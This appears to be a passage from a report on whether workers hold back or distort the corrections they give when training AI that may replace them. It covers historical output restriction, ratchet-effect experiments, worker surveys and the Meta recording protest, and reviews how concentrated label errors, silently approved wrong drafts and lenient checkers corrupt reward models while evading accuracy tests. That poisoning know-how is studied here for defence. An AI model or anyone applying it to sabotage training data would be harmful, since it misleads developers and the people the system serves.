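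But Roy didn't treat operators' talk of rate cuts as proof that fear of cuts made them stop work early. He thought only an experiment that reduced the fear could show that. The wiring room observations can't show it, because nobody varied anything there and they took place during the Depression, when the men had other reasons to make work last. In the best-known later challenge to the Hawthorne studies, Franke and Kaul used statistical analysis and found that management discipline, the Depression and the quality of materials explained most changes in output, leaving little for human relations to explain. But their data came from five women who assembled relays in a different room, so it can't show why the wiremen held back.

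### Tests of the ratchet effect

Economists have since run the kind of experiment Roy wanted, to test for the behaviour he described, which they call the ratchet effect. It occurs only when the worker knows her own ability better than the employer does and the employer can't promise not to use what it learns. Such promises are hard to make because a firm that promises never to cut a worker's rate can still give her job to someone new at a lower rate, or change the job's name. The insurer that couldn't guarantee the claims handler's pay for next year had the same difficulty.

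Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, recruited 229 people at Texas Tech University to stuff fundraising letters into envelopes for the alumni association. Each person worked for two ten-minute periods. The 42 people in the comparison group earned 20 cents a letter in both periods and averaged 34.6 letters in the first. A second group of 45 people heard beforehand that anyone who finished more than 29 letters in the first period would get only 10 cents a letter in the second.

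Stopping at 29 was worth over $3 to a typical participant, roughly a quarter of the earnings at stake. The second group averaged 29.4 letters, and 71% of its members finished 29 or fewer, against 24% of the comparison group. More than a third finished exactly 28 or 29. If the two groups were equally able, about six in ten of those who could have passed the limit held back. The others kept working and accepted the lower rate, even though the rules were simple and the penalty was certain.

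In a third version, people worked in groups of seven, and everyone's rate fell if four or more of them finished more than 29. Each person could hope that the others would hold back, and output was about the same as in the comparison group. In a fourth version, each group could first talk in private for three minutes. The share of people who finished 29 or fewer rose to 53%, although nobody could see anyone else's output or punish a colleague who broke the agreement. The fall in average output was less certain than in the individual version, but the bunching just below the limit was clear.

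Holding back also made people worse at the job. In the second period, members of the group with individual limits averaged 39.8 letters, against 44.6 in the comparison group, although most of them had kept the full rate. To test whether lower pay was responsible, Cardella and Depew ran another group in which everyone's rate dropped to 10 cents however many letters they had stuffed, and that group averaged 43.6. Most likely, people who had stuffed fewer letters had learned less about how to do it quickly. Something similar may have happened to McCann, who never discovered how fast he could make the hinge part while he was holding back.

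In the laboratory, the threat was much clearer than it is in most jobs, and only a few dollars were at stake. Cardella and Depew also describe an experiment by Bellemare and Shearer in a real workplace, a tree-planting firm. Workers there knew that a poor result in a trial period could bring them a higher piece rate afterwards, and they planted fewer trees during the trial. Roy's colleagues did much the same in front of the time-study man.

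Two papers appear to disagree about whether competition removes the ratchet effect. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found a substantial effect in the laboratory without labour-market competition and almost none with it. Carmichael and MacLeod (2000), in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*, present a theory in which firms in a competitive environment inevitably cut piece rates when workers earn too much, and workers respond by restricting output and keeping good ideas to themselves. In their theory, firms can get workers to share improvements only in some less competitive situations. As evidence, they point to the cotton-spinning industry in nineteenth-century England and to Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer that was still getting such cooperation when they wrote.

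The two results may differ because one concerns hidden speed and the other hidden methods. A fast worker takes her speed with her when she leaves, so she gains by showing it if rival firms are bidding for fast workers. But once a firm has seen a better way of doing the job, it can keep using it after the worker leaves. A feedback worker's corrections are more like methods than speed. Competition for claims handlers might encourage one to show how good she is, but it gives her much less reason to explain how she does the work.

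### A new die for cutting footballs

Most of these workers kept quiet about something of their own, but workers in Sialkot, a city in Pakistan that makes about 30 million footballs a year, misled their employers about a tool that came from outside. The case is unusually well documented because the tool was invented by the researchers who studied it. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, who describe the case in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), designed a new die, the metal cutter that a press drives through sheets of artificial leather to make a ball's panels. A standard ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, and the new die fitted the pentagons more tightly into each sheet. It cut total costs by about 1%, a worthwhile saving in an industry where profit margins average 8%.

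In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, cash of equal value to 18 others, and nothing to 79. They expected the 35 firms to start using the die quickly and planned to study how it spread to other firms. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

When the researchers asked the other firms why they had not adopted the new die, the most common answer was that employees resisted it. More than 90% of firms paid cutters by the piece. The die slowed cutters down at first, and they could not know that it would eventually be nearly as fast as the old one. Because the owner would keep the savings on material while the cutter lost pay, some cutters told owners that the die was no good. One large firm that paid its workers a monthly salary and a bonus bought 40 of the dies, although it had received nothing from the researchers.

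To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment in September 2013 with the 31 original firms still in business. They reminded the owners of 16 firms about the die's benefits and offered to demonstrate it again. The owners of the other 15 got the same reminder and offer, along with an explanation of the conflict of interest. At these 15 firms, the researchers also offered to pay one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, if they could show the owner they knew how to use the die. They included printers because the new panels required a small change in their work too.

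Each group contained 13 firms that hadn't yet adopted the die. Of those offered the payments, eight accepted and five were using the die within six months. None of the firms that got only the reminder adopted it in that time, but one did in the following six months. The researchers estimate that the offer raised the probability of adoption by 27 to 32 percentage points. The two payments totaled $270, and the die saved a typical firm about $413 a month, so an owner could have made the same offer and recovered the money in under three weeks. Atkin and colleagues suggest that owners either hadn't thought of making such an offer or expected changing pay arrangements to be more trouble than the die was worth.

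The difference between five firms and none is small, but it holds up under statistical tests designed for small samples. It is less clear why the successful offer worked. The offer combined money for the workers with an explanation for the owner, who may have stopped believing his cutters once he learned they had a reason to mislead him. The payments also got a cutter to demonstrate the die in front of the owner, which gave him better evidence than anyone's opinion. Atkin and colleagues argue that neither the reminder that the die existed nor a subsidy for the cost of starting can explain the pattern, and their later survey of owners and workers supported the view that cutters had misinformed their employers.

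The cutters were not facing replacement. The die needed slightly more labour, so demand for skilled cutters might even have risen. No union organised the resistance either. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues note in their 2014 draft that Sialkot's football industry had no unions and that the median firm had just 16 employees. A temporary loss of pay was enough to make the cutters resist. That makes the result more worrying for a developer whose system threatens something larger, but also less informative about the remedy. A month's earnings won't compensate anyone for losing a career, so a completion bonus for training an AI would have to be much bigger.

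### What carries over to AI training

The workers' motive is the part of this history that applies best to AI training. Nearly all of them expected to keep their jobs and were protecting the terms on which they did them. They behaved much as Cullen and colleagues' model predicts for a worker who will be paid less next year if they share what they know. This history is much less useful for understanding people who expect their job to end when the training is finished, as in Gans and Landry's model. For them, surveys and experiments with today's workers are a better guide.

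Workers usually gave less while keeping their work good enough to pass inspection. That fits the earlier guess that a handler would sooner leave out her reasons than let a wrong decision through. The problem in Sialkot was different, because the owners relied on the cutters' opinion of a tool the cutters didn't want. An insurer does the same when it asks its handlers whether the new system is ready to settle claims alone. It would be wise to check their answer against claims the insurer has already settled.

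But Roy's operators mostly hid speed, which is fairly easy to discover. One willing man with an ordinary drill could have shown the company how many gears fit into a shift. If a claims handler leaves out the sign she uses to spot a builder's padded estimate, the insurer can find the gap only through someone else who knows the sign, or through a run of overpaid claims. Such knowledge is safer to hide, and an employer can't assume it would notice the loss as it might notice a slow machine.

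The old quotas also depended on workers being in contact with each other. Roy's colleagues checked his output every day and told him when he had produced too much. A dozen handlers in one office could do the same. Contractors who work at home for a data firm are more like the letter-stuffers who had a shared limit but no chance to talk, and who hardly restricted their output. Three minutes of conversation changed that, so a busy group chat might be enough to get contractors to hold back too.

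Finally, few of these workers were producing data for anyone to learn from, except during a time study. An operator had to go slow for only a day or so, and could then enjoy the price he had won. If a system learned from every claim file, a handler would have to keep her notes vague for as long as the training lasted. Some people would find that hard to bear. Roy was more tired after a day of deliberate slowness than his work could explain, and McCann speeded up on the hinge part because standing around all evening was driving him mad.

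## What workers do now when they learn that their work trains AI

Some workers refuse to provide data once they learn it will train AI, even when refusing costs them money. Others say they would leave more of what they know unrecorded. It is much less clear whether anyone gives worse corrections on purpose. Survey answers deserve less weight than refused payments because respondents give up nothing by answering. Workers' behavior on the job would be the best evidence, but little of it has been reported, and the motives behind it are hard to separate.

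### What workers say they would do

The most careful evidence on stated intentions comes from an experiment in Cullen and colleagues' early 2025 survey of 1,039 American workers. Each person watched one of two short animations, chosen at random. Both showed AI doing office work, such as answering customers, filing expense reports and making slides. Only one explained that AI systems learn these tasks from recordings of people at work, and that the viewer's own data could teach an AI some of their skills. Differences between the groups should therefore reflect that explanation rather than a general worry about AI.

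The explanation was new to many viewers. Before the videos, fewer than one in ten could answer all three questions about the role of human data in AI. Afterwards, people who had seen the explanation answered an average of about 1.6 out of three new questions correctly, compared with 1.0 in the comparison group.

Cullen and colleagues then asked how willing people were to share their skills with their employer, and how they would change their work if the employer monitored it. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the explanation made no difference.

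| Response | Comparison video | Video about training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling to record a demonstration | 12.2% | 14.7% | 0.24 |
| Unwilling to document work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% | 0.03 |
| Unwilling to accept more monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% | 0.07 |
| Unwilling to share private messages about work | 18.2% | 23.9% | 0.08 |
| Unwilling to share personal AI prompts | 17.9% | 24.0% | 0.06 |
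| Would work more slowly | 11.4% | 13.3% | 0.36 |
| Would do lower-quality work | 7.5% | 7.7% | 0.88 |
| Would use monitored systems less | 18.2% | 22.9% | 0.06 |

The average refusal rate across the five kinds of sharing rose from 12.8% to 17.2%, which Cullen and colleagues report as a 35% increase. That increase is statistically significant, though most of the differences for individual kinds of sharing could be due to chance. The combined rate for the last three rows rose by 19%, which is not significant, mostly because more people said they would avoid monitored systems.

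The row on quality is the most relevant to distortion, and it barely changed. But people may not like to admit they would do bad work, and the question was about their work in general, not about correcting an AI.

Unlike the comparison video, the explanation also mentioned that employers record calls, clicks and keystrokes, so some of the extra reluctance may be a dislike of being watched. Most of these people also didn't expect to lose their jobs to AI. Only about 6% thought that within five years it could do most of their work without oversight, while 55% thought it would handle just the routine parts. Workers who expect to be replaced next year might react more strongly.

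### Turning down money

Everyone in the same survey earned money by answering surveys on the platform Prolific, and some companies are building AI systems to imitate survey-takers. As a more practical test, Cullen and colleagues described such a project and asked for permission to use that day's answers. In the comparison group, 5% refused, compared with 8% of people who had seen the explanation, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

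They also asked what people would charge for a 100-minute survey designed to train the AI. The comparison group wanted $49 on average. People who had seen the explanation wanted $13 more, but the answers varied so much that the difference could be chance. Half the participants, picked at random, also read a reminder that the researchers might use someone else's data if the price was too high. With that reminder, the comparison group asked for $37, and the explanation added $4. This roughly fits the "Experts' Dilemma" of Catalini and colleagues, which predicts that people will ask for more when they know what the data is for and settle for less when they know they have rivals.

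A later experiment tested whether people would turn down money for their data. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the March 2026 version of the paper, half of the 971 Prolific participants learned that developers can train AI on records of people's behaviour, including the participants' own survey responses. When the researchers offered a $10 bonus for past survey data, 41% of this group refused, compared with 25% of the comparison group. With about 485 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than six percentage points. The informed group was also less willing to take future surveys at their existing wage.

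This is better evidence than the table of intentions because people had to give up $10 to sound principled, and the video led roughly one in six to do so. At the rate the first comparison group asked for the long survey, $10 is about 20 minutes' pay.

The gap grew from three percentage points to sixteen between the two versions, but this doesn't show that resistance grew that much in a year, because the question and the video had both changed. In 2025 the researchers asked people for a favour, while in 2026 they offered to buy people's data, which may itself have suggested that the data was valuable. Even in the comparison group, refusals were five times as common as in 2025. The new video was also about the data that people were then asked to sell, whereas the old one was about office work.

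Self-interest doesn't fully explain the refusals either, though Cullen and colleagues read them as support for their bargaining model. One person's old survey answers would hardly improve an AI that learns from hundreds of people, so withholding them gives that person almost no protection. Some participants may have overestimated how much their answers mattered. Others may have cared about privacy or disliked helping to build their replacement.

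They also refused openly, so the researchers knew exactly which data were missing. An employer may not know this. Gans and Landry cite a figure from the 2026 version that 91% of full-time American workers could name at least one thing they could do to limit what their employer records. Few workers would therefore lack a method, though the figure doesn't measure how many use one.

### Sharing with colleagues but not with AI

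Workers who don't want to write down what they know for an AI may not want to write it down for other people either. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, tested this with 61 professionals in sales, marketing, human resources and management. Each worked through a realistic case from their own field. Sales staff, for instance, negotiated with a customer who wanted a bigger discount than they were authorized to approve. Participants wrote down what they would do, explained why, and discussed it with two simulated coworkers. A language model then condensed this into a "skill", a set of instructions that others could reuse. Half the participants had to decide whether to let human professionals use their skill, and the other half had to decide whether to let AI systems use it.

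Thirty of the 31 people asked to share with humans agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 asked to share with AI. The difference is statistically significant, but would not have been with one fewer refusal in the AI group. When Song and colleagues also offered to put the material into an actual repository, the answers were broadly similar.

People who agreed to share with AI didn't clearly withhold more than people who agreed to share with humans. In both groups, nearly nine in ten released their written decision and their reasoning, and just under two-thirds released their conversations. Those who withheld something were often protecting somebody's privacy. One participant, who was sharing with humans, thought a discussion of an employee's annual review was too personal to pass on. A developer who found such conversations missing from an insurer's files would be wrong to assume that the staff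 had withheld them to protect their jobs.

Five of the 30 people in the AI group mentioned fear of replacement, compared with one of 31 in the other group. One person worried about AI "replacing you because you have trained AI to replace your functions". But seven people in the AI group worried that their advice would be applied out of context, and several doubted that a machine could handle the feelings involved in a complaint or a performance review. So at least some of the reluctance came from professional judgement about where the advice would be safe to use.

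The participants learned who would reuse their work only after they had finished it, and few had guessed what the study was about. They could still decline to share the work, but they could no longer do the task badly on purpose. An employee who knows from the start that her files will train a system can do either.

### Teaching a machine to be fair

To find out whether people change the data itself, researchers have to tell them beforehand that an AI will learn from it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) did this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone offered $1 out of $6 would therefore gain a dollar by accepting, but many people reject such offers because they seem unfair.

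In five experiments, participants who learned that their choices would train an AI to make proposals held out for fair splits more often than other participants, even when they would never benefit from the training. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, published by the researchers' own university, WashU, reports roughly 200 to 300 participants per experiment. Payouts were between $1 and $6, and holding out cost some players "a few bucks", according to WashU. Participants who had trained the AI kept holding out more often when they played again, even though they knew they were no longer training anything.

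An AI trained on these choices would learn that people reject unfair offers more often than they normally do. That is a problem for a developer who wants an accurate record of behaviour. But people did this even when they had nothing to gain, unlike a claims handler who gives strategic feedback to protect her salary. It is also unclear whether they meant to influence what the AI learned. The researchers didn't ask about motives, and Kool told the university that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences.

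The same team reported three more experiments on this question in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025). The AI learned to respond to proposals, and some participants would later make proposals to it themselves. Those participants stood to gain financially from accepting unfair offers, because they would get money at once and teach the AI to accept such offers, which would let them keep most of the next sum. Participants rejected the unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberate calculation.

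Both papers find that knowing they are training an AI doesn't make people coolly self-interested, although the papers come from one laboratory and involve small sums. This complicates the economic models, in which a worker who supplies a negligible share of the data has almost no reason to hold back. If people give up a dollar because an offer offends them, a contractor among thousands might also do less than her best because the arrangement offends her, regardless of the effect on her future. Some workers who the models predict will obstruct the training may also never calculate whether doing so is in their interest.

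### Meta's recordings and Colleague Skill

The clearest case of resistance inside a large company is at Meta. Gans and Landry recount from press reports that in April 2026 the company installed software on employees' computers that recorded mouse movements, keystrokes and screen activity to train its AI systems. Meta was cutting about 10% of its workforce at the time, and many employees believed the recordings would train their replacements. More than 1,600 of them signed a petition asking Meta to cancel the programme or make it optional. By June, Meta had scaled the programme back.

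These workers had real jobs to lose, unlike Treiman's players. But their employer was also recording their screens, which many people would object to even without AI, so we can't tell from the petition how much of the anger came from fear of replacement. The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that the protest helped change Meta's mind.

The employees complained publicly and asked for a way to opt out, and Meta eventually collected less data than it had planned. Some may also have moved their conversations elsewhere or clicked at random to confuse the software, which a petition wouldn't reveal. People may turn to hidden methods mainly when open ones fail. If so, a company that ignores a petition could end up with more data, but of lower quality.

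In China the dispute was about copying individuals. A tool called Colleague Skill takes one person's workplace materials and, as Song and colleagues describe it, turns their habits and rules of thumb into instructions that an AI can follow. If a worker's messages and documents are already on file, the tool can copy her without her cooperation, even after she has left the job. To keep her methods out of the copy, she has to write less down from the start.

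Chinese workers responded to Colleague Skill by building tools of their own. Building a tool is a much more deliberate act than answering a survey, but a handful of programmers can do it, so it is little evidence of how many others would use the tools or how well they work. The tools matter more because they could make withholding knowledge easier. Software that kept a worker's notes vague for her would make withholding worthwhile for people who now wouldn't bother.

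### Surveys of "sabotage"

Surveys in which workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI give much larger numbers. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, put the share at 29% in April 2026. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) gave a similar figure in July, but the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation unless they prove to come from different surveys.

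The headline overstates the threat to training data. Of those who admitted to sabotage, 30% said their main reason was fear of losing their job to AI. If that share holds for the 29%, only about 9% of all workers sabotaged AI mainly out of that fear.

"Sabotage" also covers several different acts. Fortune's list includes deliberately producing low-quality work to make AI look ineffective. The cutters in Sialkot did something similar when they told owners that the new die was no good. Such work might persuade a manager to drop an AI tool, but it spoils a model only if it later ends up in the training data. A single percentage for the whole list doesn't show how many people did this, how often, or whether any system learned from it. Writer also has a commercial interest in how companies introduce AI, which is a reason to see the exact questions before relying on its number.

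Fortune suggests that smaller pay rises may explain the resentment. It cites a paper from Apollo that compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. After 2023, real wage growth in the occupations most exposed to AI slowed by 6.7 percentage points relative to the others, with no statistically significant effect on employment. This looks more like the pay cut in Cullen and colleagues' model than the job loss in Gans and Landry's. But the paper didn't measure sabotage, so the link between sabotage and slower wage growth is Fortune's conjecture.

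### Contractors who teach willingly

Tens of thousands of people apply to train AI systems and seem to do it in good faith. The Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes a pseudonymous writer, Katya. She had moved from freelance journalism into content marketing, and then AI automated much of that too. When Mercor invited her to apply, it depressed her that she might train a model to do the work that ChatGPT had taken from her. But she was short of money and needed somewhere to live, so she took the job.

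She found she enjoyed the work. With several hundred others, she made up questions that users might ask a chatbot, wrote ideal answers and listed in detail what made them ideal. The pay was good and working with the model was interesting. She said it felt like a real job. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and its managers later cancelled it. When Mercor offered her another project on a Sunday evening, she joined the introductory call within the hour and worked until she had to sleep.

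Her behaviour fits the economic models. She had already lost the job that holding back might have protected, and hundreds of others were teaching the same system. Doing careful work might bring her more assignments, other people would review any careless work, and she had agreed to have monitoring software on her computer. Even someone with much stronger feelings about AI might have worked hard in her position.

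Believing that the work will destroy jobs doesn't seem to stop people from doing it. Many of the American data workers in a survey by the union CWA, reported by De Stefano, thought they were training their own replacements but did the work anyway, and 54% were worried about surveillance. Some contributors have a more positive reason. One participant in the experiment by Song and colleagues found AI extremely useful at work because it drew on other people's contributions, and was happy to contribute in return.

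But these workers all agreed to train AI. A marketing writer who finds the idea intolerable doesn't sign the contract, so she appears in neither the union's survey nor the data firm's files. An employer that starts recording its whole staff will include people who would have refused, so it can't expect the same goodwill. It is also unclear how much effort the willing workers make. Katya enjoyed writing her lists of standards, but only someone who knew her trade could tell whether she had included her best tricks.

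### Whether anyone gives bad corrections on purpose

None of these studies measured whether workers whose jobs are at risk knowingly give worse corrections. Refusal is well documented, both in an experiment with money at stake and in the protest at Meta. The evidence for evasion is weaker, mostly what people say they would do, along with the tools that Chinese workers built. Only two findings come close to showing distortion. Treiman's players changed what an AI would learn, but no job depended on it, and the people who told pollsters about low-quality work may not have been training anything.

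At present, a developer therefore has more reason to expect missing data than deliberately false corrections. Closer study could change that, because distortion is the hardest of these behaviours to detect from outside. A false correction looks like any other, whereas a refusal leaves an empty row. Roy found out what his fellow drill operators were hiding because he worked beside them for eleven months.

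## How withheld and distorted corrections change the trained model

The harm from bad corrections depends more on how they are distributed across kinds of cases than on how many there are. A model can learn well from data with many scattered errors, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones in every kind of case. It can learn the wrong answer from far fewer errors if they all concern the same kind of case. Missing corrections can have the same effect and are harder to repair.

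### From votes to scores

A reward model turns a score gap into a probability using the Bradley-Terry rule, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. The same rule gives the score gap that matches a known probability. If a share p of people prefer letter A to letter B, training moves A's score minus B's toward ln(p/(1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. This gap is negative if most people prefer B.

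Suppose an insurer's system drafts two letters for each of many water-damage claims. Letter A agrees to pay and letter B refuses. Handlers choose A 90% of the time, so the gap is 2.20. Then the office carelessly records a random 20% of the choices the wrong way round. In every hundred choices, A keeps 72 of its 90 votes and gains 2 of B's 10. This leaves A with 74% and narrows the gap to 1.05, but the reward model still scores A higher. Random reversals can't change the order until they reach half of all labels.

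Suppose instead that the errors all fall in burst-hose claims, which make up 5% of the total, and that handlers reverse 60% of their choices there. Only 3% of all labels are wrong. But in the burst-hose claims, A keeps 36 of its 90 votes and gains 6 of B's 10, so its share drops to 42% and the reward model learns to prefer refusing.

| Reversed labels | Share of all labels | Preference for A in burst-hose claims | Score gap |
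|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| At random | 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| Only in burst-hose claims | 3% | 42% | −0.32 |

The last row assumes a reward model that can tell burst hoses from other leaks. A model that couldn't would treat all the claims alike, with 87.6% support for A, and would continue paying everyone. Making the distinction can therefore produce worse results here, because the model learns the bad rule for the claims where the handlers applied it.

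*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the standard model assumes all annotators share one underlying set of preferences. That assumption doesn't allow for people who answer differently on purpose. If one handler in an office of twelve deals with all the burst hoses, her choices about them become the office's preference. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that in the worst case a single strategic contributor can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad.

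A bias too small to reverse any clear preference can still matter in close cases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a preference that moves from 50% to 53% because of the raters' state. The shift is only 0.12 in log-odds, but it is always in the same direction, and ordinary training doesn't remove it. Reward models can also exaggerate such biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of answers had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences, but −0.12 with people's. Further training then passes the exaggeration on to the AI system.

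### What label errors did to reward models

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026, Cambridge Judge Business School) compares the effects of scattered and concentrated errors. Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 pairs of chatbot answers after swapping some of the labels, then counted how often each model's preference on new pairs differed from that of a model trained on the original labels. The table gives the results for the smaller of his two models.

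| Labels swapped | Preferences that changed |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did nearly as much damage as swapping half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them. Honest people also make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so this kind of damage can happen without anyone intending it.

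Swapping a small share of the labels barely changed the model's accuracy on the test pairs, which is the usual quality check. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. Wu also had the models pick the best of up to 64 answers to a question. The model trained with half its labels swapped chose no better than chance, yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

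*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used graded ratings instead of simple choices and found a similar tolerance for random error. Average accuracy on a standard test of reward models was 84.3% with clean ratings, 80.4% with a quarter of them random and 75.7% with half random. Making half the ratings random did less harm than swapping half the labels because a random rating is sometimes right by luck. Shifting the ratings systematically did little damage, with accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%. A handler who marks every letter one point too low, for example, still ranks the letters correctly. An error teaches the model a wrong preference only if it favours one kind of answer over another.

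Developers' data already contains many ordinary errors, which makes a small, concentrated distortion hard to see. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, the public dataset that Wu used. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people check 100 random labels from the same dataset. The checkers judged 13 to be wrong and 18 too close to call. Both error rates are far above the 3% that reversed the burst-hose decision. Min and colleagues also reversed 4% to 7% of labels to favour flattering or long answers. They could trace these labels better with a small set of test cases chosen to expose that particular bias than with a general test set. An insurer looking for distorted corrections about burst hoses therefore needs test cases about burst hoses.

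### When a wrong draft goes through

Reversing labels distorts the training data, but a worker can also skew a model's training without entering anything false. Suppose a handler reviews 1,000 drafts, in which the system got 950 routine claims right and 50 exceptions wrong. She corrects 10 of the exceptions and lets the other 40 through.

If the developer treats an unedited draft as approved, the training data contains 40 exceptions with the wrong answer and 10 with the right one. Training on this data reinforces the system's mistakes. It can keep getting every exception wrong and still get 95% of claims right.

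The developer will see an even better figure if it tests the system against the handler's own record. A system that repeats all 50 mistakes agrees with that record on 990 of 1,000 claims. A system that handles every exception correctly agrees on only 960, because it contradicts her 40 approvals. The test would therefore rank the worse system higher.

A careless handler who skipped the photographs on four claims in five would have the same effect, since she would also miss about 40 of the 50 exceptions. The developer could limit the damage by training only on drafts that somebody edited. The system would then have 10 good examples of exceptions instead of 50, but no false ones. It would also lose the 950 routine approvals, though it was probably learning little from most of them.

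Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran a closely parallel experiment with maths problems. They rewarded a model for matching an answer key of wrong answers the model itself had produced. It finished 8.5 to 10 percentage points behind the same model trained with a correct key. During training, though, its average reward was 149% higher, because it already tended to give those answers. A developer watching only the rewards would have thought training was going very well.

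Zhu and Kang found a similar loss from mistakes made by people. They found errors in 372 of 600 exercises in turning questions into database queries. Models trained on the original exercises were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. A training method designed to compensate for noisy labels did not reliably recover the lost accuracy.

Random errors often do less damage than systematic ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one of those studies, a model trained with the rewards reversed for a random 40% of questions scored 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% when trained with clean rewards. But another model in the same study collapsed when 30% were reversed, so no single error rate is safe for every system.

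### Why the same people can't fill the gap

Collecting more corrections makes up for missing ones if the gaps are accidental or depend only on something the developer can see. Statisticians call the second condition "missing at random". *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) defines it to mean that, once we know an item's visible features, the chance that its label is missing doesn't depend on what the label would have been. For example, an insurer that has reviewed only half of its marine claims and all of its others can count each reviewed marine claim twice.

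Strategic withholding breaks this condition, because whether a correction is missing depends on what it would have revealed. The handler corrects the exceptions that anyone would spot and lets through the ones that only she understands. If the insurer has her review 10,000 drafts instead of 1,000, she sees 500 exceptions and lets 400 through. The system still gets wrong answers for 80% of the exceptions, and it now has ten times as many of them to learn from. Giving more weight to her honest corrections doesn't help much either, since they concern a different and easier kind of exception.

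Workers who withhold corrections strategically choose which ones to skip, so experiments that delete feedback at random provide little evidence about the effect on the model. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, simulates skipped ratings by removing each one with a fixed probability, which may be a fair picture of a distracted rater.

The missing information has to come from another source, such as a second handler who knows the same things or a record of how the claims turned out. A developer can sometimes estimate how many exceptions are missing, but the estimate doesn't supply the right answers.

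### Thin explanations, lenient scoring guides and phone calls

A model may learn little from a correct decision if the worker doesn't record the reason for it. For example, a claims handler might pay for a kitchen floor because the boards around the split hose are clean, but not write that down. If she pays ten such claims and eight happen to be in kitchens, the system may learn to pay kitchen claims and refuse a bathroom claim where the boards are just as clean. A few hundred varied examples would probably fix this, but a rare kind of claim may never produce that many.

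There is little direct evidence on short explanations, though *Shape of Thought* (2025) tested bad ones. A small model learned maths from worked solutions, some of which were nonsense with invented formulas. With up to a quarter of them completely flawed, it did about as well as a model trained on solutions written by people. Beyond a quarter, its accuracy fell steadily, by up to 9 percentage points when all the solutions were flawed. This is reassuring about a few careless explanations in a subject with plenty of examples, but less so about leaving out the one sentence that would have told the system to look at the boards.

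A scoring guide that is too generous can stop the system from learning. For example, a guide might give full marks to any repair estimate within $1,000 of the right figure, so an estimate that overpays by $600 for a kitchen floor would pass. A common training method has the system attempt the same claim several times and reinforces the attempts that score above average. If every attempt gets full marks, none is above average, so there is nothing to reinforce.

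*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening in two small models trained to do long sums with a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one. After about 50 of the 500 training steps, the checker was passing nearly all the models' wrong answers, and the models stopped improving well short of the level they reached with an accurate checker. When the checker accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, fewer wrong answers qualified at first, but the models did even worse, apparently because the checker was now pushing them in one direction. A guide that allows overpayments but not underpayments could likewise push an insurer's estimates up.

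Checkers that were too strict did less harm. Even one that at first rejected nearly every correct answer only delayed learning, because the models found a form of answer it accepted. Strictness did lasting damage only when the checker rejected every answer in some area, which left the model nothing to learn from there.

An expert can also leave criteria out of a scoring guide. Gupta and Joshi report that incomplete guides reduced performance gradually, whereas guides with reversed criteria cut one model's score from 23.4 to 2.9. So an expert who omits her best criterion probably does much less damage than one who reverses it. But more reliable grading can't make up for the omission. In another study Gupta and Joshi cover, a strong AI grader applied its scoring guides reliably, yet judges who didn't use the guides preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts.

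If the handler settles all 50 exceptions by phone and the insurer leaves those files out of the training data, the system is trained only on the 950 routine claims. It will then apply the ordinary rule to exceptions, even though nothing it was taught is false. A test drawn from the same files also contains no exceptions, so the system can score 100% on the test while handling only 95% of real claims correctly.

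### What a stronger model can work out for itself

Gaps do less harm if the model already knows what the worker left out. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 100 questions each in coding, finance, health and law. Without extra training, it gave acceptable answers to 96% to 100% of them and beat nearly all the versions trained further on partly wrong data. An AI wrote the questions and another graded the answers, so the test may have been easy. The paper is also inconsistent about how much harm 10% to 25% of wrong data does. But models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, and for general professional knowledge a developer may well do better with no corrections than with unreliable ones.

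A strong model of late 2026 could probably tell from the kitchen floor, without help, whether the leak was slow or sudden. Slow leaks stain the boards around them, so clean boards suggest a sudden burst. The insurer therefore loses very little when the handler leaves the box empty.

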